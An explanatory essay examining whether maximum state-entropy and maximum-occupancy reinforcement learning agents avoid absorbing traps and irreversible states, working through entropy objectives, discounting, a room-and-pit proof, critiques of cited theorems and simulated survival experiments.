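# Do maximum state-entropy agents avoid traps and irreversible changes on their own?

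## State entropy, traps and the ways of counting time

A maximum state-entropy agent is a learning program rewarded only for spreading its time as evenly as possible over the states it can reach. It uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring reward. Researchers use such agents to explore an environment before anyone has decided what the agent should do there. An agent that falls into a hole and cannot climb out stops exploring, so one might expect a maximum state-entropy agent to avoid holes without any safety rule. Whether it avoids them depends on how one measures evenness and counts time.

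### The objective

The usual model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each pair of state and action, a list of probabilities for the next state. At each step, the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the process moves to the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. It may use everything that has happened so far, but a stationary policy uses only the current state, though it may choose at random. Together, the policy and the starting point determine the share of time the agent spends in each state, which is called the visitation distribution, d.

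Shannon entropy turns d into a single number:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

The sum runs over all states, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An agent that spends all its time in one state has entropy 0. With n states, the maximum is log n, which the agent reaches only by visiting all n equally often. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, study the opposite problem of keeping entropy low. They note that the gap log n − H(d) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of d from the uniform distribution, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Entropy is easier to interpret as exp(H), the effective number of states visited. An agent that spends half its time in one state and a quarter in each of two others has an entropy of 1.04 nats, or about 2.8 effective states.

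The objective goes back to Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), who asked in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* what an agent could usefully learn in an environment with no reward. They proposed, as one natural answer, a policy whose d has the highest entropy available. The hope is that an agent that can get everywhere will later do well at tasks nobody had in mind during training. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, point to a formal version of this. If the later task is to reach some unknown goal state, a policy with an even spread has the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the smallest shortfall against the ideal when the goal is the least convenient one. They trained a simulated humanoid this way, and it learned to crawl and to stand up without being rewarded for either. More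 recently, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *A Value-Based Approach to Maximum Entropy Exploration*, recommend the objective for pretraining and for collecting data when rewards are rare or do not exist yet.

Whether these agents avoid traps and irreversible changes depends heavily on what their designers count as a state. *SEMDICE* (2025), a study of simulated robots that move in continuous space, computes entropy by laying a 51 × 51 grid over two coordinates and counting the visits to each cell. Mutti and colleagues gave their simulated "ant" robot 29 numbers as input but maximised entropy over only seven of them, its position and the orientation of its torso. Damage to such a robot would lower its state entropy only by limiting the positions and orientations it can reach afterwards.

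### Three ways of counting time

Measuring the share of time an agent spends in a state requires a rule for how much each step counts. Pr(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t.

Under a finite-horizon objective the run lasts T steps and every step counts the same:

d_T(s) = (1/T) Σ Pr(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

Mutti and colleagues use this one. Hazan and colleagues use a discounted objective, under which the run never ends but each step weighs only γ times as much as the step before it, with γ between 0 and 1:

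d_γ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. At γ = 0.99 the first hundred steps carry 63% of the total weight. Adamczyk and colleagues object to discounting for exactly this reason. The discount factor sets a timescale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and an explorer ought to care about states that lie further off than that. They prefer a long-run objective, which weighs all the steps of an endless run equally:

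d_∞(s) = lim (1/T) Σ Pr(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1, as T → ∞

If an agent wanders for 1,000 steps and then stands still forever, the standstill has no weight with a horizon of T = 1,000 and a weight of about 0.00004 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. In the long-run average, it has a weight of 1, so the wandering has no effect.

### Traps, one-way doors and recurrent sets

An absorbing state, or trap, is a state that the agent cannot leave, whatever action it takes. A one-way door is a transition after which the agent can never return to some earlier states, though it may still move freely. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can never return to a state where the vase is whole, but it can still drive around the house.

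Under a stationary policy in a finite world, the agent eventually enters a recurrent set, a group of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every member. A trap is a recurrent set with one member. The agent's long-run share of time in states outside every recurrent set is zero, however many steps it spent in them. The number of those steps depends on the leak rate ε, the probability per step that the agent passes from a region it can roam into one it cannot leave. For any constant ε above zero, the agent is certain to leave the first region eventually, and at ε = 0.001 it stays there for 1,000 steps on average.

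Some research on state entropy assumes that there are no traps. Mutti and colleagues assume that, whatever the policy, the agent settles into a single long-run pattern of visits, in order to "exclude the presence of unsafe behaviors or dangerous states". Adamczyk and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Their test world has a cliff whose states they label absorbing, but an agent that falls off returns to the start. The high entropies in these two papers are therefore weak evidence about how such agents behave when there are real traps.

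### One run or many

The three formulas above all contain Pr(s_t = s), which is a probability over possible runs of the same policy. They average the state distributions over runs and then take the entropy of that average, which gives across-run entropy. Taking the entropy of the states in each run first and then averaging those entropies gives within-run entropy.

Suppose a coin toss at the start puts the agent in state A or state B, and both are traps. Averaged over many runs, the agent spends half its time in each state, so d = (½, ½) and the across-run entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, the maximum for two states. But in any single run the agent stays in one state forever, so the within-run entropy is 0.

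Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a result about a slightly larger case, in which the agent begins in a start state with two actions. TEST leads to one of two traps, depending on an unknown fact about the world, so the agent learns something by taking it. RANDOM leads to either trap with equal probability and reveals nothing. Every policy that maximises discounted across-run entropy chooses RANDOM and then stays in whichever trap it reaches. At γ = 0.99, their formula gives an across-run entropy of 0.742 nats, while a single run has 0.056 nats, all from the one step in the start state. The example shows that across-run entropy can be as high as the environment permits even when every run is trapped from the first move. It cannot show whether an agent that could avoid the traps would do so, because both actions lead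 to one.

Average within-run entropy can never exceed across-run entropy. Entropy is concave, so averaging the runs' state distributions and then taking the entropy gives at least as much as averaging the runs' entropies. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to visit each once. A policy with no memory of past visits can maximise across-run entropy by picking a room at random each time it is in the middle, but on some runs it visits the left room twice and never visits the right one. To maximise within-run entropy, the agent needs a memory so that it can go left, come back and go right.

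The literature does not always distinguish within-run entropy from across-run entropy. In *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*, Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023) aim to maximize the entropy of one finite run, and illustrate this with an agent that covers a 4 × 4 grid without stepping on any cell twice. But the objective they write down averages over runs before taking the entropy. This makes no difference in a deterministic grid with a deterministic policy and a fixed start, since only one run is possible. Mutti and colleagues also point out that practical methods compute entropy from a finite batch of experience. If the batch is a single run, this gives the within-run entropy, and as the batch grows, the result approaches the across-run entropy.

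### Two other entropies

State entropy differs from the entropy in ordinary "maximum entropy" reinforcement learning, which measures the randomness of the agent's actions. In that approach, the agent maximises its task reward plus α times the entropy of its policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each available action), where α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth (*Mean Flow Policy Optimization*, 2026). In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) compare the effects of adding each kind of entropy to a task reward. Action entropy typically adds random variation along one preferred route, while state entropy spreads the agent over several routes. When they put an obstacle across the best route in a simulated manipulation task, the agent trained with state entropy often found a way round it.

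Path entropy is the entropy of an agent's whole run, which sums the unpredictability of its successive actions and of the transitions that follow them. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure and proves that if transitions are deterministic, the policy with the highest path entropy chooses every action with equal probability. Path entropy can grow without limit as a run gets longer, as Akshay and colleagues observe, whereas state entropy never exceeds log n, where n is the number of states.

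An agent that always walks clockwise around a ring of 100 states has a long-run state entropy of log 100, but its path entropy and action entropy are both zero because every step is predictable. If an agent is instead stuck in a trap where it randomly presses two buttons that do nothing, its state entropy is 0, while its action entropy is log 2 at every step and its path entropy grows by log 2 with each press. The maximum occupancy principle in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) uses a discounted form of path entropy. The paper excludes the useless buttons by defining absorbing states as ones where the only action left is to stay. An argument that an agent avoids traps because of its path entropy therefore needs a separate proof for state entropy.

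### The room and the pit

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to explore three rooms as evenly as it can. It can move safely between two of them, but each attempt to enter the third risks damage that would end its exploring for good. If it stays in the two safe rooms, it gets a middling entropy every time. If it tries to enter the third, it gets either a higher entropy or a much lower one. In the paper's illustration, trying the third room is the better policy if the robot maximizes the average of its within-run entropies. Staying away becomes better only with enough added risk aversion. A more dangerous third room would presumably make staying away better even without that addition, but in this case the caution comes from the risk aversion rather than the entropy.

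The room-and-pit world is simpler still, with 100 states. Ninety-nine of them form the room, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The last is the pit, a trap the agent can step into from anywhere in the room. If the agent's counted time is spread evenly over the room, its state entropy is log 99 = 4.595 nats. If the time is spread evenly over all 100 states, with a hundredth of it in the pit, the entropy is log 100 = 4.605 nats. If all the counted time falls in the pit, the entropy is 0.

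Including the pit therefore adds at most 0.010 nats, or one extra effective state, while getting stuck there can lose the agent all 4.595. This imbalance is the intuition behind the claim that a maximum state-entropy agent needs no separate rule against traps. But an agent that maximises entropy will still include the pit if it has any way of reaching 4.605 nats, because that is more than 4.595.

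## The argument that a trap collapses state entropy

The strongest argument for inbuilt caution uses the long-run objective, because an endless run makes any repeated risk a certainty. In the room-and-pit world, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of stepping into the pit on each move has a long-run state entropy of 0, while an agent that never steps in can reach up to 4.595 nats. Under this objective, gaining one extra state never justifies any risk of the pit.

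### The proposition and its proof

Suppose an agent starts in the room and follows a stationary policy. Suppose also that, from any room state, the agent has some chance of reaching any other without passing through the pit. Let e(s) be the probability that the agent, when in room state s, steps directly into the pit.

*Proposition.* If e(s) > 0 for at least one room state, then d_∞(pit) = 1 and the long-run state entropy is 0. If e(s) = 0 for every room state, the entropy is above 0 and equals log 99 when the agent divides its time evenly. The best policy of this kind therefore never enters the pit.

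*Proof.* Let s* be a room state with e(s*) > 0. From anywhere in the room, the agent can reach s* in at most 98 steps and fall on the next one, so it always has a positive chance of falling within 99 steps. Let q be the smallest such chance over the 99 starting states. Because the policy is stationary, q is the same for every block of 99 steps, so the probability that the agent is still in the room after k blocks is at most (1 − q)^k. The expected number of steps in the room is therefore at most 99/q. Over T steps, the expected share of time in the room is at most 99/(qT), which goes to zero as T grows. In the limit, the state distribution puts all its weight on the pit, so H = −1 × log 1 = 0. If instead e(s) = 0 everywhere, the agent stays in the room and keeps visiting all 99 states, which gives an entropy above 0 and at most log 99.

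The argument depends on seven conditions:

- The clock is endless and every step counts the same. With a deadline or a discount, the steps before the fall would keep some weight.
- The policy is stationary, so the risk does not fade with time.
- The agent keeps returning to the states from which it might fall.
- The pit is permanent, and nobody restarts the agent.
- The pit is a single state and the only trap. An agent that went through a one-way door into a larger region would still have some entropy there.
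- Every room state offers at least one action with no risk of falling, and the agent can tour the room using only such actions.
- Whoever computes the policy knows where the pit is.

If the agent starts inside the room, a slightly weaker conclusion holds even without the third condition. An agent with any chance of ending up in the pit must eventually stop returning to its starting state, so that state has a long-run share of zero. At most 98 room states and the pit can then have nonzero long-run shares, so the entropy is again at most log 99. A stationary policy that sometimes enters the pit can therefore at best tie with one that never does. They can tie only in across-run entropy, because every run that ends in the pit has a within-run entropy of 0.

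The second condition matters more than it may seem. For agents that nobody resets, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives the probability of surviving t steps as the product (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁)…(1 − ε_{t−1}), where the leak rate ε can differ from step to step. It concludes that such agents "inevitably collapse into permanent absorption" whenever they cannot avoid irreversible hazards completely. That is true if the leak rate is constant, but not if it falls fast enough. If the leak rates are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product tends to 1/2, so half of all runs never fall into the trap. An agent that keeps track of time, or one that randomises once at the start, could therefore take some risk early on and then stop.

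### Every leak counts the same

In the long-run average, a leak rate of one in a billion gives an entropy of 0, the same as a leak rate of one in two, while a leak rate of exactly zero allows 4.595. This jump makes the argument strong, because the agent cannot gain coverage by giving up a little safety.

The jump also means that the objective gives no guidance when every available policy carries some risk of entering the trap. All of these policies score 0, so an agent has no reason to prefer one that avoids the trap for a billion steps to one that avoids it for two. The same problem arises in structural engineering, where *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026) models a building that can collapse from any of its working conditions. The building's long-run distribution is (0, 0, …, 0, 1), with all the weight on collapse, and the paper calls this trivial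 because it offers "no insight into the system's operational life". The paper instead measures how the building performs before it collapses. The designer of a robot that runs some risk with every step would need to do something similar.

Some exploration methods make the risk unavoidable. *An Intrinsically-Motivated Approach for Learning Highly Exploring and Fast Mixing Policies* (Mutti and Restelli, 2019) requires the agent to choose each action in each state with some minimum probability, so that it collects data on every action. The minimum is 0.1 in three of the paper's test worlds and 0.01 in the fourth. If every room state had an action that stepped into the pit, a minimum of 0.01 would put the agent in the pit within 100 steps on average. Its long-run entropy would then be 0 whatever it did with its other actions.

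### Why explorers use the long-run objective

Researchers also have reasons unrelated to traps for preferring the long-run objective. Adamczyk and colleagues object that a discount factor limits how far ahead the agent looks. They add that a discounted method evens out the agent's discounted time across states, and that in practice it is hard to recover the undiscounted long-run distribution from the result.

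Their algorithm, EVE (EigenVector-based Exploration), works with the long-run distribution from the start. It gives the agent a reward of −log d(s, a) for taking action a in state s, where d(s, a) is the long-run share of time the agent spends on that pair. Rarely used pairs earn more reward, and the average reward equals the entropy of d. But the reward depends on d, which depends on the policy, which depends on the reward. Other methods deal with this by running the policy repeatedly to estimate d. EVE instead writes d(s, a) as the product of two numbers, one that reflects where the pair leads and one that reflects how the agent reaches it. It computes both from a known map of the environment's transitions, without running the policy.

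EVE maximises entropy over state-action pairs, which changes the size of the collapse. Suppose each state in the room-and-pit world has four actions, and one action in each room state leads to the pit. An agent that stays out of the pit can use at most 99 × 3 pairs, so its entropy is at most 5.69 nats. An agent in the pit can still alternate between four useless actions, which gives it up to log 4, or 1.39 nats, so staying out is far better.

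### Methods that assume there are no traps

EVE's theory excludes traps, so it provides no evidence that maximum state-entropy agents avoid them. The proof that the calculation converges assumes irreducibility, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Specifically, it needs a number m such that the agent could get from any state–action pair to any other in m steps. No such m exists in a world with a pit, because an agent in the pit can never reach the room. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026), an earlier version of the work, makes the same assumption in its convergence theorem.

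If the algorithm were applied to a world with a pit, it might also be slow to learn to avoid the pit completely. Adamczyk and colleagues note that each update changes the probabilities of actions but not which actions are possible. If this held there too, an agent that started with some chance of stepping into the pit would still have some chance after any finite number of updates. By the proposition, its long-run state entropy would still be 0.

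In the paper's cliff world, where a fall only sends the agent back to the start, Adamczyk and colleagues report that the agent has to steer away from the cliff to continue exploring, which is at least evidence that it avoids setbacks. They also report that EVE reaches the maximum possible entropy over state–action pairs. These findings cannot both be exact, because maximum entropy over pairs would require the agent to choose every action equally often in every state, including the step off the cliff.

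A second long-run method, from *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Tarbouriech and Lazaric, 2019), makes the even stronger assumption that the agent keeps visiting every state under every stationary policy, so it can't get stuck even if it tries. The agent must measure some quantity in every state, like a single mobile station that monitors pollution at many sites. Its long-run loss is the average over states of σ²(s)/d(s), where σ²(s) is the measurement noise in state s. Tarbouriech and Lazaric say it is unclear whether their setting really needs the assumption, but their loss does need something like it in the room-and-pit world. Every stationary policy there leaves at least one state with a long-run share of zero, so every policy has an infinite loss and the agent has no reason to stay out of the pit.

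A weaker assumption, which *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls unichain, requires only that the agent end up in the same recurrent set wherever it starts. It allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good. A leaky policy in the room-and-pit world satisfies this assumption, since the agent always ends up in the pit. The cautious policy does not, because an agent that starts in the room stays there and one that starts in the pit stays in the pit. A theory that requires every policy to be unichain therefore excludes the cautious policy, which is the one the collapse argument supports.

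Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, criticised the assumption that there are no traps. They pointed out that it allows an algorithm to explore by simply favouring rarely visited states, whereas most physical systems "would break before any reasonable exploration has taken place". When they dropped the assumption, they added a separate safety rule that restricts the agent to policies guaranteed to be safe, and the agent explores as well as it can within that limit.

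### A test for even coverage that a frozen agent passes

A result about even coverage can easily be false if it leaves out irreducibility, and Mutti and Restelli's theorem is an example. They describe the agent's movements under a policy with a transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from each current state (row) to each next state (column). Each row sums to 1 because the agent must end up in some state. If each column also sums to 1, the matrix is doubly stochastic. Their theorem is that the long-run distribution is uniform, and so has the highest possible entropy, if and only if the matrix is doubly stochastic.

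Now take a world of 100 states in which the agent can always stay where it is, and suppose that it always does. Its transition matrix is the identity matrix, so every state is absorbing. Every row and column sums to 1, so the policy passes the test, and its entropy should be log 100 = 4.605 nats. But the agent never moves, so its entropy is 0.

The test confuses whether the uniform distribution is stationary with whether it describes a particular agent. Under the identity matrix, an agent never leaves its starting state, so 100 agents placed one in each of 100 states would stay evenly spread. The uniform distribution is therefore stationary, but so is every other distribution, and the one that describes a particular agent depends entirely on where it starts. In their proof, Mutti and Restelli consider a slightly uneven distribution and find that it would require a state that always leads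 back to itself. They reject this possibility because, they argue, such a state can only have a share of 0 or 1. But if an agent that never moves starts in state A with probability 0.7 and in state B with probability 0.3, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3.

The theorem holds if the chain is irreducible, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other under its policy. There is then only one stationary distribution, and the share of time the agent spends in each state matches it in the long run from any start, so a doubly stochastic matrix guarantees even coverage. Mutti and Restelli note in their background section that a chain has a unique steady state if it is ergodic, which includes irreducibility, but their theorem does not require this. To make the agent spread out faster, they also cap the entries of the doubly stochastic matrix that the policy should imitate. A cap of 0.7,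 which they use in some experiments, excludes the identity matrix but still allows a matrix that splits the states into two sealed rooms of 50 each. The agent would then only ever see half the states, and its entropy would be at most log 50, or 3.91 nats.

The test does favour avoidance in the room-and-pit world. The pit's column already contains a 1, because the pit always leads back to itself, so any chance of entering it from the room pushes the column's sum above 1. A policy that visits every part of the room equally often and never enters the pit passes the test, but the theorem then gives it an entropy of log 100, as if the agent spent a hundredth of its time in the pit. An agent that stands still wherever it starts also passes.

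States that are hard but not impossible to leave cause a related problem, which irreducibility does not fix. Mutti and Restelli's algorithm relies on a lower bound for the entropy, which is log n minus n times the squared distance between the policy's transition matrix and the nearest doubly stochastic one. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent leaves A with probability 0.01 per step and B with probability 0.001. It can reach each state from the other, but it spends 10/11 of its time in B, so the entropy is 0.305 nats. The distance is only 0.009, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.693 nats, which is higher than the true entropy. The proof fails because it sets to 1 a factor that grows as the states become harder to leave. An agent trained on this bound could therefore get a nearly perfect score while spending most of its time in a near-trap.

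### How far the argument reaches

These problems don't affect the proposition, since its proof assumes neither irreducible dynamics nor a doubly stochastic matrix. But it covers only small traps. If the room had 200 separate pits and the agent were equally likely to end up in each, its long-run across-run entropy would be log 200, or 5.30 nats. This is more than the maximum entropy possible in the room, even though the agent would end up stuck in every run.

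The argument also covers only traps that the agent could enter from states it keeps revisiting. The start state in the example from Viteri and colleagues is not one of these, because the agent leaves it after one step whatever it does, so there is no long-run entropy for a trap to take away. If the agent would face the same risk repeatedly, over an infinite time horizon and under a stationary policy, the argument does show that avoiding a small trap completely is best.

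## Agents that maximise the entropy of their future paths

The collapse argument applies only to an endless run in which every step counts the same. Agents that maximise path entropy have a reason to avoid traps even when future rewards are discounted, because they collect reward at each step and a trap can stop it. The best-developed theory of this kind is the maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, who propose it as an account of animal behaviour in which the goal is to keep moving and eating is a means to that.

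### Why a trap is worth nothing

An agent that follows the principle maximises the expected value of this return:

R = Σ γ^t [−α ln π(a_t | s_t) − β ln p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ as a result. The reward is larger for less likely actions and less likely transitions. The weights α > 0 and β ≥ 0 set how much actions and transitions count, respectively. Most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, so that only actions count. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the reward must be logarithmic if it falls smoothly as the probability rises and the reward for a path is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

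The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there on. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the value into what the agent earns now and the discounted value of wherever it goes next:

V(s) = α H(A | s) + β Σ π(a | s) H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The first sum runs over actions and the second over actions and next states. H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice, and H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen. In a deterministic world, H(S′ | s, a) is zero.

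The best policy gives each action a score, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, a rule known as a softmax:

V*(s) = α ln Z(s)

π*(a | s) = exp{[β H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)] / α} / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of exponentials over the actions available in s. In an absorbing state where the only action is to stay, Z(s) has a single term and the next state is certain, so the first equation becomes V* = γV*. With γ below 1, the only solution is V* = 0. This is the lowest possible value, because no state can have a negative one, so the agent steers away from such states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". A dead agent may have high thermodynamic entropy, but the principle counts only what the agent can still do.

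The trap has a value of zero only if it allows a single action. If it allows k actions that all do nothing, its value is α ln k / (1 − γ), which is as high as anywhere else when k equals the number of actions available outside. A designer who models death as a state where every action remains available but has no effect therefore removes the agent's incentive to avoid it.

Some reinforcement learning methods measure entropy relative to a uniform choice. The agent's reward in each state is then H(A | s) − ln |A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of actions available. This reward is never above zero, and it is also zero in a trap with only one action. The best policy therefore picks every available action with equal probability, whatever the danger. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried this version in a grid world, the agent died very quickly. They note that using the same fixed set of actions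 for comparison in every state, including traps, restores the original behaviour, because it changes the original entropy reward by the same amount everywhere.

### One fatal action among four

Suppose an agent has four actions in every state outside a trap. Three are safe and lead to states just like the present one, and the fourth leads to a trap with one action. Only action entropy counts, with α = 1. Each safe action contributes e^(γV) to Z and the fatal one contributes e^0 = 1, so

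V = ln(3e^(γV) + 1)

and the probability of the fatal action is 1 / (3e^(γV) + 1), which equals e^(−V). For γ = 0.5, substituting x = e^(V/2) gives x² = 3x + 1, so x = 3.30 and V = 2.39. The other rows of the table come from solving the equation numerically.

| γ | V | Chance of the fatal action per step | Average steps until death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.39 | 9.2% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10.99 | 0.0017% | 59,000 |
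| 0.99 | 109.9 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

When γ is close to 1, the chance that the agent takes the fatal action is about 3^(−1/(1−γ)), which shrinks exponentially as the agent looks further ahead. This is because including the fatal action adds a little entropy only to the current choice, while dying removes the entropy of all later choices.

The chance of a fall never reaches zero, because a softmax gives every available action some probability. The policy is also stationary, so by the proposition about the room and the pit, the agent eventually dies and its long-run state entropy is 0. At γ = 0.9, a robot that acts ten times a second would last about an hour and forty minutes on average. At γ = 0.99, the average is far longer than the age of the universe, so the eventual fall hardly matters in practice.

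### Staying alive in simulated worlds

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several worlds where the agent could die. For comparison, they trained a survival agent, which gets a reward of 1 for every step it is alive. In most comparisons, they made the survival agent act randomly some of the time, choosing how often so that both agents lived about equally long. These experiments therefore show how varied the agents' behaviour is for a given lifespan, but do not show that maximising path entropy keeps an agent alive longer than aiming for survival directly.

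The first world has four connected rooms of 5 × 5 cells, each with food in one corner. The agent can move to any neighbouring cell or stay put. It loses one unit of energy per step, can store up to 100, and can do nothing once its energy reaches zero. When γ was 0.99 and only action entropy counted, the agent roamed through all four rooms and visited every cell unless each meal was very small. When its energy was low, it stopped varying its route and headed for food. The survival agent spent most of its time near one food source, even though 45% of its choices were random. An agent that moved entirely at random died before it had seen much of the world.

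In another experiment, the agent was a mouse chased by a cat, with a home the cat could not enter and a single food source outside it. The mouse died if the cat caught it or if it ran out of energy. It learned to lead the cat around an obstacle and then reach the food while the cat was out of the way. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while up to 90% of the survival agent's circuits were clockwise. The mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught to reach the food when it was close to starving.

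The cartpole is a cart on a short track with a pole hinged on top. The agent pushes the cart left or right, and the run fails if the cart reaches the end of the track or the pole tilts more than 36 degrees. A survival agent that took no random actions kept the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from failure. The path-entropy agent kept swinging the pole from side to side and used much more of the track than the survival agent did. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call such behaviour "somewhat risky". The path-entropy agent avoids the trap because it needs to keep acting, but it has no reason to stay further from failure than that requires.

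They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, with γ = 0.999 and no reward except action entropy. The robot died if its torso dropped too low or rose too high. It learned to stay up, walk, spin and sometimes jump, and it travelled much further from its starting point than a survival agent with a similar lifespan. When they added a food source and limited the robot's energy, it went straight to the food and then wandered in various directions.

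### When unpredictable transitions shorten life

When β is above zero, the agent also earns reward when the world is unpredictable, which can draw it towards danger. In one version of the four-room world, every action in one room sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a higher β spent more time in that room, while those with a higher γ spent less, because the random movement makes it hard to reach food reliably.

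In the cartpole world, each push on the right half of the track failed with probability η, and the cart then received no force. An agent with β = 0 spent less time on the right as η increased. Agents with positive β spent more time there than agents that ignored transition entropy, and for some values of β and η this substantially shortened their survival.

The same trade-off was much milder for the four-legged robot. The researchers added noise to its movements in one half of the arena. When the noise was strong enough to make falling likely, robots with a low β avoided that half, but raising β attracted them to it again. Almost all still survived nearly to the end of the 1,000-step episodes, so seeking noise had little effect on survival.

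Transition entropy can also depend on what happens to others. In a world without death, the agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent used the lever only to vary its own actions. With β = 1, the agent left the fence open almost all the time, because a free pet makes the next state harder to predict.

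### Acting on beliefs about hidden food

These agents know the state of their world exactly. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) extend the principle to agents that must act on beliefs. Their world is a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source runs out and refills at random, and the agent can tell whether a source has food only when standing on it. The value function therefore depends on the agent's position, its energy and the probability it assigns to each source being full. As before, only action entropy counts towards value. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the value of every state with no energy to zero because the run ends there.

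When the agent had more than about half its maximum energy, it acted unpredictably and moved back and forth between the two food sources. Below that level, it headed for food. It could therefore manage the risk of starvation with incomplete information, although it knew how likely food was to appear and disappear.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with an active inference agent, which chooses actions that lead to preferred states and informative observations. All living states were equally preferred, and a penalty applied to death. A setting called the inverse temperature, d, controls how consistently this agent picks the action it rates best. At d = 0.8, the two agents lived about equally long, but they used the grid differently:

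| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent standing on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

Raising d from 0.5 to 10 increased the active inference agent's average life from 539 steps to 4,883. Over the same range, the entropy of its positions on the grid fell from 2.7 nats to 0.7, or from about 15 effective cells to two. At d = 10, it spent 99.8% of its time on one food source. The longest-lived agent had the lowest state entropy because standing still on a food source is safest in this world.

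The comparison depends in part on the penalty for death, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to choose. With no penalty, many versions of the active inference agent rated being nearly dead above being well fed. With the penalty that followed from the stated preference against death, the agent was so cautious that its behaviour was nearly deterministic at low energy. They used an intermediate value, which let the agent survive and explore. The maximum occupancy agent needed no such penalty, but it did need the assumption that death leaves it no further choices.

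### Keeping away from the edge

A cautious agent should also avoid states where a small mistake could be fatal. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show that action entropy can produce this caution, provided a designer first specifies which states count as failures. Their agents maximise a task reward plus α times the discounted entropy of their actions. If the designer forbids every action that would make failure inevitable, the action entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of actions left. This lowers the value of states with few safe actions and of the states that lead to them.

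In one example, a grid has a cliff at the bottom and a goal on the right. A fence blocks every step off the cliff, so an agent beside it has three actions instead of four, and its action entropy there is at most 1.10 nats rather than 1.39. As α increased, the agent's most likely route to the goal moved further from the edge. The fence already prevented falls, but the wider margin would help if something later disturbed the agent's movements.

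A designer who doesn't use a fence can penalise failure instead, but the agent still gives every action some probability, as in the four-action example, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty can push the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level, and that above some finite penalty, an agent that always takes its most likely action is safe. In the four-action example, even without a penalty, an agent that chose at random among its three equally likely best actions would never die and would keep an entropy of ln 3. But for any fixed penalty, a high enough weight on entropy, α, makes the agent unsafe again, so the penalty has to grow with α.

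One test of the effect used a pendulum that the agent had to keep from falling more than 90 degrees to either side. The reward encouraged a lean of 40 degrees, at which the pendulum would eventually fall. Agents trained with a higher α held the pendulum closer to upright, and their most likely actions kept it up under stronger random disturbances. A one-legged hopping robot also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and some versions stood still.

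In the same cliff world, the goal is absorbing, so the agent cannot leave it, but all four actions remain available there. With no task reward, an agent that started on the right headed for the goal because no other state offered more action entropy. Its long-run state entropy would therefore fall to zero. The fence keeps this agent away from the cliff, but the goal has no fence, and the entropy reward draws the agent into it.

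### Doomed states that still pay

An agent may enter states where it can still do many things but can no longer get back to safety. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, call these entropy traps. They study the same combination of task reward and action entropy as Massiani and colleagues. In some tasks, such as flying a quadrotor, only a narrow range of actions keeps the vehicle under control. After a mistake, all actions may be about equally bad, so the agent loses little task reward by choosing at random, and it keeps earning entropy reward until it crashes.

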